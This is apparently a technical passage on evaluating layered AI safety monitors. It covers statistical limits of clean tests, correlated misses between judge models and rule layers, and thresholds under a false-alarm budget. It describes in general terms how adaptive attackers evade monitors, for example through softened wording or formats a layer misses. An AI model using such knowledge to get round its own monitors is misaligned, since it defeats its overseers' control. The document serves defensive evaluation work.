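Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what a clean test predicts. Someone who begins with no information about the failure rate and sees no failures for a time t₀ should expect a further time t without failures with probability:

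t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. For a monitor that has just flagged 300 harmful cases in a row, the formula gives a 50% chance of flagging all of the next 300 and about a 9% chance of flagging all of the next 3,000.

They also found that repairs bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most common faults first. In the test record of one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A team that patches a monitor after each successful attack may well see the same pattern.

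The argument applies only partly to AI monitors. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. A monitor is often more like these systems than like a flight computer, since it can process thousands of stored cases in minutes. Its targets are also usually much less strict, and testing can easily check the 1% target in the earlier example.

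Good test material is usually harder to get than computing time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. More of the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct. For a monitor, the oracle is the set of labels. A developer can't show a miss rate of 0.1% with labels that are wrong 3% of the time, however many cases there are. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the lowest rate testing can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence available.

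Kaur calculates that a clean test is weak evidence when failures are rare. On a set of 520 prompts, the size of a popular public benchmark, a system with a failure rate of 0.1% is 77% as likely to produce a clean result as one with a rate of 0.05%, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart. Even a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts does little to distinguish a failure rate from half that rate once the higher rate is below about 0.0014%.

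A test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a benchmark where an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. These success rates are hypothetical, and a developer would need to know a real team's rates before giving its failed attempts that much weight.

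### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a layer before they test it, perhaps from earlier versions or similar monitors. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a prior, which specifies how plausible every possible miss rate was before the test. When a test produces few or no misses, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the prior, and few people could justify every detail of one.

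*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that safety claims are rarely certain and that expert judgement is hard to avoid. Conservative Bayesian inference, which the same research group helped develop, requires much less from the expert than a full prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to study how much driving it would take to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe.

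The expert states a single belief, such as 80% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1%. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test, so the confidence it reports is a minimum for every prior that fits.

Suppose the claim is that a layer misses no more than 1%, and the test finds no misses. The worst prior puts the expert's 80% exactly at 0.1%, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean test is still as likely as possible. If θ is the expert's confidence, ε the rate the expert believes in, p the claimed rate and n the number of clean cases, the resulting confidence is:

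θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.1% and p = 1%, confidence reaches 95% after 173 clean cases, compared with 299 under the standard limit. With θ = 0.5, it takes 326. The two 95% figures measure different things. Under the standard limit, a layer with a miss rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the layer's miss rate is at most 1%, given the expert's belief.

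The saving is useful but modest. An expert with 80% confidence in a rate of 0.01% would still need about 1,730 clean cases to support a claim of 0.1%. The method also gives no confidence in a rate at or below ε, so a developer can't use it to claim more than the expert already believed.

A single miss sharply lowers confidence. In the example, confidence is 98% after 300 clean cases. If one of the 300 was a miss, we also need to assume a lowest realistic miss rate, say 0.01%. Confidence then falls to 44%, and reaching 95% takes 621 cases in total, more than the 473 the standard exact limit requires. The drop is so large because the worst prior now puts the expert's 80% at a miss rate of 0.01%, where even one miss is very unlikely, so the miss is strong evidence against the expert's belief.

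If the expert allows a miss rate of zero, the single miss rules out all of that 80%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some priors, no amount of later testing without a miss can then be enough. This is a serious drawback for AI monitors, which usually miss something in demanding tests.

The calculation also assumes that test cases are independent and that the miss rate stays constant. Test sets for monitors often contain many variations on a few attacks. Three hundred versions of ten attacks may provide little more evidence than ten cases, so treating them as independent would make the developer too confident. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may be correlated.

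*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers test records in which assessors can't be sure what kinds of failure occurred. It calculates the confidence for each possibility and uses the lowest. A developer could do the same when a few labels are disputed, but could lose much of the confidence if one of the disputed cases might be a real miss.

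The main weakness is the starting belief, θ. Reliability engineers can sometimes base it on how often similar systems turned out to be as good as their makers expected. AI monitors have a much shorter record, and attacks on them change quickly, so a developer would often struggle to justify a θ of 80%.

### Changed traffic and people who adapt

All these methods estimate the miss rate on cases like those in the test. That rate is an average over different kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of one version of Karne's requests and 6% of another. If 10% of harmful traffic resembled the first version and the rest resembled the second, it would miss about 14% overall. If half resembled the first, the same monitor would miss about 46%. A confidence limit calculated for one mixture wouldn't apply to the other.

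Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that the reliability of ordinary software can vary greatly between sites. Kaur extends this point to AI, arguing that a measured failure rate also depends on how testers try to produce failures, how they score the results and which threats they consider.

Old evidence may keep some value if the change is small. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a vehicle that moves to a new setting, where 9% of situations are adverse instead of 14%. In its example, 1,000 clean cases from the old setting were worth about 120 from the new one, so the evidence lost almost nine-tenths of its value even though the new setting was apparently easier. New attacks usually make a monitor's job harder, which gives the developer less reason to count old tests.

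Testing each kind of case separately helps when the mixture changes, because a layer that misses no more than 1% of every kind also misses no more than 1% of any mixture of them. But this takes many more cases. With eight kinds and 300 clean cases of each, there could be as much as a 34% chance that at least one of the eight limits is wrong. To be 95% confident in all eight together, the developer would need 505 clean cases of each kind, or 4,040 in total, and the results would not apply to kinds that weren't tested.

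Sampling live traffic can reveal new kinds of attack, but slowly. Suppose the probe in the earlier example misses 10 of the service's 100 harmful requests a month. A random 5% sample of what the probe passes would contain one miss about every two months. If a new attack raised the miss rate to 60%, the sample would contain about three a month. A reviewer who recognised them would probably notice a change that large, but a rise from 10% to 15% could go unnoticed for a long time.

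The miss rate is harder to estimate for people who adapt, because they look for the cases that a layer misses. Suppose a layer misses 0.1% of its test set, and all of those misses are in one unusual format. An attacker who discovers the format can use it for every request, and the layer will miss them all. Anyone the attacker tells can do the same. The 0.1% figure is correct for the test set, but it doesn't limit the miss rate against this attacker.

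A developer can learn more about that risk by paying skilled people to attack the layer and recording how much time and how many attempts they need to first succeed. This measures the effort an attack takes rather than a miss rate, and it applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and persistence. If a tester finds a method that works repeatedly, the developer should assume a miss rate near 100% for anyone who knows the method until the layer is fixed and retested.

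## Measuring whether layers fail together

A developer has to run both layers on the same harmful cases and count how many both miss, because the layers' separate miss rates don't determine that number.

### The exact formula for two layers

The miss correlation, written φ (phi), summarises that count. Score each harmful case 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it. Then φ is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' scores, and for miss rates p₁ and p₂:

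joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that this formula is exact for two layers that judge the same inputs in parallel. The product p₁p₂ is the share of harmful cases that both layers would miss if they were independent, and the second term is the additional share they miss because their misses overlap. For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases, the square root is 0.09, so a φ of 0.4 gives 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046. The pair therefore misses 4.6% of harmful cases, more than four times the 1% expected from independent layers. The second layer still catches 54% of what the first misses, compared with 90% if the two were independent.

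φ is hard to interpret when the layers' miss rates differ, because it can reach 1 only if they are equal. If one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 50%, φ can't exceed 0.23, even if the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one does. A φ of 0.2 would mean almost complete overlap for that pair, but only a modest amount for two layers at 10%. It's safer to report the joint miss rate alongside φ.

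Joint misses are also rare, which makes them hard to measure. In a test of 300 harmful cases, two independent layers that each miss 10% would miss about three of the same cases. If a developer sees exactly three joint misses, the 95% exact interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, which corresponds to a φ between about −0.09 and 0.21. A test large enough to check one layer against a 1% target can therefore leave a lot of doubt about how much the layers' misses overlap.

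With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to show how often all the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of cases and every pair misses 1% together, so that every φ is zero. If each pair misses the same 1%, all three layers miss it, ten times the 0.1% you get by multiplying their miss rates. If each pair misses a different 1%, no case gets past all three. The developer therefore has to count the cases that all the layers miss.

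### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe overlap with the beta factor, β. This is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls it the standard treatment of common-cause failure. If n layers each miss a share p of harmful cases, and their other misses are independent, then approximately:

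joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The table compares independent layers at 10% with layers that have a β of 10%.

| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Under this model, the common cause makes all the layers miss together in 1% of cases, however many layers there are. Adding more of these layers would therefore never quite bring the service in the earlier example down to the 1% joint miss rate it needed. Halving β to 5% would lower the joint miss rate of three layers to 0.59%.

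The model assumes that the common cause disables every layer, which may be true of five judge models but is less likely for a judge and a keyword filter. A layer that doesn't share the common cause can bring the joint rate below the limit. Developers also lack a long record of AI monitor failures from which to estimate β. The formula is most useful for questioning a plan that relies on many layers of the same kind.

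### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped to avoid common causes of failure through N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority answer. The idea came from spare hardware, where separate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a paper from a NASA project, points out that the benefit of redundancy doesn't automatically carry over to software, whose failures come from design mistakes.

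Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss their work with each other.

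Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random cases, so that a shared test wouldn't remove shared faults. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more cases and checked the results against a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of cases. But on some cases as many as eight failed together, which would practically never happen if programs this reliable failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

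Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers in the experiment had worked too casually, that the acceptance test was too short, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the main UCLA study had tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but programs in their own experiment had often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated.

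The NASA project gave them further support. It used 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and its analysis also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. But Lyu, one of the critics, later wrote a paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, that still described fault correlation as debatable.

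The figures in the reply show that redundancy helped even though the failures overlapped. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a group of three failed on about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, a group of three would have failed almost 500 times less often than a single program.

AI coding agents seem to have the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, but would have reduced it to less than one if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures occurred where the specification was especially hard or ambiguous. Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful,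 and 11,844 of the combinations they tested had no failures.

### Why hard cases cause joint misses

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why separately developed programs can fail together, even if nobody shares any code or ideas. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their result to AI systems that write and check software, and the same equation works for two monitors. Let a and b be the two monitors' probabilities of missing a particular case. If the monitors are independent on each case, then over all cases:

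joint miss rate = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and two monitors each miss 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each monitor misses 55% of those. Both monitors then have an overall miss rate of 10%, but their joint miss rate is:

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325, or about 3.3%

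Here φ is 0.25, although neither monitor affects the other. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce the joint rate to 1.7%, instead of the 0.1% expected if they failed independently. Karne's results may partly reflect this, since all seven monitors were worse at catching the requests that the model answered.

Littlewood and Miller added in 1989 that building systems with deliberately different methods can make different cases hard for each system. Suppose the second monitor catches all of the hard cases and misses 11.1% of the easy ones. It still misses 10% overall, but the pair misses 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.111 = 0.5%, half the 1% expected if the monitors failed independently. The covariance is negative because each monitor does better on the cases where the other does worse. Few real pairs are likely to complement each other this well.

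Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly argue that a safety method that fails more often can deserve research priority if it fails under different conditions from the others. They compared seven safety methods with seven general ways such methods could fail, and tentatively concluded that many methods share the same weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns training, so it can't be used to estimate φ for monitors.

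Monitors bought from different companies can still share weaknesses. Ghanem argues that two companies with no formal ties can license the same model or train on the same public data, so independence should be measured for each pair. Human reviewers may also lose some independence if they see a model's verdict before forming their own. Ghanem offers this as a hypothesis with only indirect support, but a developer could test it cheaply by hiding the verdict from some reviewers.

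### Shared errors across language models

Many stacks contain more than one language model, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. Several recent papers have measured this in panels of judge models that vote on an answer. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) for the uncertainty in a panel's vote implies that n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth this many independent ones:

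effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 5. Measured panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

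Shared errors are hard to predict from how the models were made. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested whether judges share more errors within a model family or prompt style, and found that neither explained the overlap. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Using different models therefore probably helps a little, but a substantial correlation remains.

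Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

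These results apply to majority votes, whereas an any-flag stack needs only one monitor to catch a harmful case. At least one of the 15 models was correct on 98.4% of the legal questions, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models have many chances to pick the right option, and a monitor that flags harmful cases by luck will flag harmless ones too. Still, a poor result under majority voting doesn't prove that a second model would catch nothing new.

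The problem may grow as models improve. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. If that continues, a second strong model will add less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

Yang directly measured joint misses for layers that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as running a command that deletes a database. The test used 1,119 labelled actions: 560 that should be blocked, 180 that deserved only a warning and 379 that were harmless. The stack had one rule layer with 174 text patterns and four judge models, one from OpenAI and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. The rules and the judges all read the text of the proposed action.

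The difference between a pair of judges and a mixed pair was large.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The φ between the two judges is about 0.43, so adding one to the other stops only about half of the remaining leaks. The rule layer is less accurate than either judge, but it stops almost 90% of what the judge misses.

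To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint rate if each had the stack's average miss rate, g. The average is geometric, so for two layers g is √(p₁p₂):

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rule layer with a judge about 2.1.

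When layers overlap completely, the figure for equivalent layers falls to its lowest possible value, or floor. The joint miss rate can't be higher than the better layer's own miss rate, so the floor is ln(smallest miss rate) ÷ ln(g). This is 1 for two layers with equal miss rates and 1.62 for layers that miss 5% and 50%. For the second pair, a value of 1.7 would be close to complete overlap, so the figure means little without the floor.

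The pattern held across all the pairs. When Yang counted every action that a layer didn't block outright as a miss, apart from the 180 warning cases, any two judges together were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer and a judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek judge, tested on two of the three sets of actions, formed pairs worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers with the other judges.

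A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how many of the other layers' misses it caught. Yang formed each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted how many of the group's misses another layer would catch. Across the four groups, the rule layer caught 86 misses and the judge left out of each group caught 22, although the rule layer and the judges had similar miss rates on their own. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the groups' misses, because the judges already caught the actions that those rules added. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught nine of the groups' misses.

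#### Where the rules were weak

The rule layer worked much better on familiar test cases. Yang had developed the rules using one set of actions and patched them after examining a second. On these sets, the rules missed about 6% of harmful actions. On a third set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. Even if its failures are independent of the other layer's, a layer that misses 53% of harmful actions lets through about half of those the other layer misses.

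The evidence about overlap was also weaker there. The mixed pairs were worth 1.75 to 2.05 layers, but their miss rates were so unequal that their floors were 1.54 to 1.73. With only 87 harmful actions, Yang couldn't establish that mixed pairs overlapped less than pairs of judges.

Yang then used 558 cases of risky code written by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the misses in the mixed pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A rule layer and a judge therefore can't be counted on to perform as well as two independent layers on every kind of traffic.

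#### Verdicts and versions that changed the results

Besides blocking, allowing or warning about an action, a layer could ask for human review. The OpenAI judge asked for review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges asked for review of 2 to 17. The OpenAI judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a request for review counts as a catch, or 9.8% if it counts as a miss. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and in each case the OpenAI judge looked better when review counted as a catch.

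The right count depends on whether a person must approve the action before it runs. Yang had no data on reviewers, so the study reports both counts.

The judges also changed without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field naming the model that had answered. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar set but only 32% in the set used to develop the rules, so comparing the two sets partly meant comparing model versions.

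A version change can alter miss rates considerably. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 and flagged 76. Much of the drop in misses probably came from a greater tendency to flag. The overlap changed less. With fixed versions throughout, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and mixed pairs 1.88 to 2.18. A developer should still record which model answers each call.

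#### Why independence remained unproven

A φ near zero can mean that a test was too small to detect an association. Before collecting the new judge results, Yang therefore set a standard for calling two layers independent. The standard used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses a case the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses a case the other caught. Independent layers have an odds ratio of 1, and Yang had to show that the true ratio lay between 0.5 and 2.

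None of the mixed pairs met the standard. For one pair, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with anything from a helpful negative association to a strong positive one. All four pairs met a looser standard, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30, but Yang rejected it as too weak because two judges whose misses were clearly associated also met it.

The cause of the judges' overlapping misses is also uncertain. Yang estimated that difficult cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how the study measured difficulty and counted review. The rest might come from something the models share, or from difficulty that the measure failed to detect.

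The study did not include attackers who adapted to the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and may then need to fool only the judge. Yang warns developers not to treat a value near two layers as protection against such an attacker.

### Three quantities that people call overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around a small open model, using automated attackers that adapted to the safeguards. They found that researchers use words like "overlap" for three different quantities, which need different tests.

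| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable requests | Attack each layer separately and compare which harmful requests succeed | Whether attackers can obtain the same harmful content past each layer, perhaps with different wording |
| Shared misses | Run every layer on identical inputs | Whether two layers miss the same input |
| Leaks from the assembled stack | Attack the layers working together | How much harm gets through in use |

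The φ formula applies to shared misses, which Yang also measured. Two layers can be vulnerable to the same requests but share few misses, if one catches the wording that gets past the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work confused shared vulnerability with shared misses. Yang cites that version's φ values as similar to those for pairs of judges, but the similarity is weak support because the two studies measured different things.

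#### A control with no safeguards

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer separately, the layers appeared to have similar weaknesses. Across the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model, a text classifier that blocked almost everything, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the attack several times on the model with no safeguards. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, with an average φ of 0.62.

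No pair of safeguards exceeded that level by more than 0.026, well within the measurement error. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was present. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between the layers. The layers were still far from independent, but the experiment couldn't show that their designs caused the overlap.

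Comparing only two control runs would have been misleading. On a second model, the first two runs agreed with a φ of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. A third run lowered the average φ between control runs to 0.30, and the result was no longer clear. Attacks rarely succeeded on that model, so a few requests could change φ a lot.

The control, an unprotected model, was also useful for interpreting shared misses. Two of the safeguards had a φ of 1.00 on the same 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them and both passed on whatever the unprotected model produced. A developer who includes the unprotected model in the test can distinguish layers with the same weaknesses from layers that do nothing.

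#### Why the assembled stack did worse

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to use tests of separate layers to predict how much harm would get past a stack. For a stack of six layers that excluded the guard model, they counted the requests that had succeeded against all six when each was tested alone. From this count, they predicted that 47% of requests would get past the stack, but 57% did when they attacked the whole stack. The best single layer let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the rate by about 7 percentage points, less than half the predicted reduction.

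On the first model, the test could detect a difference for five stacks. All five showed the same error, with measured leaks 7 to 10 percentage points above the prediction. Each of the four attacked pairs leaked at least as much as its better layer alone. On the second model, the predicted leak rate for the six-layer stack was 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%.

Testing the layers separately also underestimated false refusals. Those tests suggested that all seven layers together would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. The additional 23 in every 100 were prompts that no layer had refused alone. On another set, the stack refused 398 of 400.

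These errors occurred partly because some safeguards change what the others receive. One adds instructions for the model, and another replaces the prompt with altered copies, so an activation probe reads different activations than it did in its own test. An attacker facing the whole stack also searches for weaknesses differently from one facing a single layer.

This is less of a problem for layers that only read an input and return a verdict. If they all judge the same fixed set of inputs, the number of cases that every layer misses is exactly the number that get past an any-flag stack. That count can still be a poor prediction once attackers adapt or one layer changes what another reads.

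Alotaibi and Ahmed's results come from two small, older models and 100 harmful requests, so the size of the errors may not apply to current products. Their guard model let through 3% of requests under one automated attack and 19% under another, which suggests that any overlap figure is specific to the attack used to measure it.

Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed agree about testing the whole stack, but they are more doubtful that correlations between pairs of layers can identify the best ones to combine, because the correlations they measured were indistinguishable from the control. The test should include harmless traffic. When they included it in their experiment, they found that the seven-layer stack was almost unusable.

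## Combining verdicts under a fixed false-alarm budget

Under the any-flag rule, adding a monitor catches more harm but raises more false alarms, just as lowering a single monitor's threshold does. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless cases can together flag up to 2%, so if their thresholds stay the same, the pair may catch more harm than one monitor only because it flags more cases. A fair comparison holds every stack to the same false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of harmless cases it may flag.

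### Resetting the thresholds together

Under the any-flag rule, the monitors have to share the budget. If n monitors raise false alarms independently and each has the same false-alarm rate, a total budget B allows each one:

rate per monitor = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n)

With a false-alarm budget of 1%, two monitors may each flag 0.50% of harmless cases, three may each flag 0.33%, and seven may each flag only 0.14%. Adding a monitor therefore means setting stricter thresholds on the others, which then miss more harmful cases. If the monitors' false alarms overlap, each may flag a little more of the harmless cases.

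The developer can measure how much the monitors' false alarms overlap instead of assuming independence. All the monitors first score the same large set of harmless cases. Because their scores have different scales, the developer converts each score to a rank, such as the top 0.5% of that monitor's harmless scores. The developer then applies one cut-off rank to every monitor, counts the harmless cases that at least one of them flags, and adjusts the cut-off until the count fits the budget, which is 100 cases out of 10,000 for a budget of 1%. The monitors judge the harmful cases only after the cut-off is set. The developer should also check the false-alarm rate on a fresh set of harmless cases, since thresholds fitted to one set usually do slightly worse on another.

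The monitors can get unequal shares of the false-alarm budget. A strong monitor might get 0.8% and a weaker one 0.2%. Because a search over unequal shares can also give the whole budget to one monitor, the best any-flag pair never does worse than its better member on the data used for the search. It can do worse on new data, especially if the search used few harmful cases.

The harmless set also has to resemble the service's own traffic. Karne set thresholds to flag 1% of one collection of real chatbot prompts and found that they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. Resetting the thresholds on the second collection changed which monitor was best. gpt-oss-safeguard missed fewer harmful requests than WildGuard with thresholds set on the first collection (162 versus 177), but more with thresholds set on the second (270 versus 258).

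Checking a very low false-alarm budget takes a larger set of harmless cases. A budget of 0.05% allows five flags in 10,000 cases, and the 95% exact interval for that rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.12%. Fortunately, harmless cases are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

### Comparing the rules at equal false-alarm rates

In the earlier example of three independent monitors, each missed 10% of harmful cases and flagged 1% of harmless ones. Any-flag missed 0.1% of harmful cases, but its false-alarm rate was almost 3%. To compare the rules at a 1% false-alarm rate, we need to assume how each monitor's miss rate changes with its threshold. Suppose each monitor's scores for harmless and harmful cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with the average for harmful cases 3.6 standard deviations higher. This reproduces the 10% miss rate at 1% false alarms.

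| Rule | Each monitor's false-alarm rate | Each monitor's miss rate | Stack's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Any-flag | 0.33% | 18.5% | 0.63% |
| Two-of-three | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| All-must-flag | 21.5% | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| Average of the three scores | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.004% |

Every row has a total false-alarm rate of 1%. Any-flag is still far better than a single monitor, but two-of-three now does better than any-flag. All-must-flag, which missed 27.1% of harmful cases with the original thresholds, now does almost as well as any-flag.

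Averaging does best because it uses how suspicious each score is, while the other rules use only whether each score crosses a threshold. Under averaging, three mildly suspicious scores can together trigger a flag, even if none of them would trigger one under any-flag.

The example favours averaging because its monitors are equally good, respond to the same harm and make independent errors. If only one monitor can detect some kind of harm, averaging its high score with two low ones may leave that harm unflagged. A keyword filter that recognises a known attack string should probably be able to flag a case on its own.

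### Karne's test of pairs

The results were much less encouraging when Karne stacked real monitors. Karne tested seven monitors, which form 21 pairs, on the 344 requests that the protected model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153 of them.

With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best any-flag pair let through only 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag the same share, that monitor alone let through 116. A looser threshold could therefore have produced 37 of the pair's 45 additional catches without a second monitor.

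At a shared budget of 1%, no any-flag pair did better than the best single monitor. The table shows how many requests six of the pairs let through.

| Pair | Any-flag, separate 1% thresholds | Any-flag, shared 1% budget | Expected at shared budget if misses were independent | Averaged ranks, shared 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 163 | 149 | 133 |
| Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 121 | 208 | 208 | 172 |
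| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 166 | 203 | 180 | 181 |
| WildGuard and attention probe | 162 | 205 | 186 | 194 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 144 | 216 | 216 | 305 |
| Qwen3Guard and linear probe | 214 | 274 | 269 | 225 |

Karne attributes the result to the monitors' shared weakness, and in 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors did miss the same request more often than independent monitors would have. But even without that overlap, only one pair would have let through fewer than 153 requests, and only four fewer. The stricter thresholds increased misses more than the overlap did. Lowering gpt-oss-safeguard's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% increased the number of requests it let through from 162 to 238, and the same change increased WildGuard's from 177 to 221.

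These explanations are compatible. If softer wording makes every monitor score harmful requests almost the same as harmless ones, many harmful requests will score close to the threshold, and a slightly stricter threshold will lose many detections. Monitors that separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly should lose fewer, as in the bell-curve example.

Averaging the monitors' ranks let through fewer requests than any-flag for 13 of the 21 pairs. Only the pair of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard beat the best single monitor, letting through 133 requests instead of 153. Averaging worsened all six pairs that included Llama Guard 3, because its weak rankings cancelled out the better monitor's. Stacking all seven monitors at the 1% budget let through 184 requests.

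The best choice also depended on the false-alarm budget. With a 5% budget, WildGuard alone let through 80 requests, fewer than any of the pairs above, while gpt-oss-safeguard's count stopped falling at 108. A developer who can accept more false alarms should try lowering each existing monitor's flagging threshold before buying another monitor.

Small differences in these results mean little. gpt-oss-safeguard gives so many cases almost the maximum score that numerical noise decides some of its verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Its figure of 153 comes from a majority vote over three runs, while Karne's separate test of different thresholds gives 162. The best any-flag pair's 163 is practically a tie with either figure.

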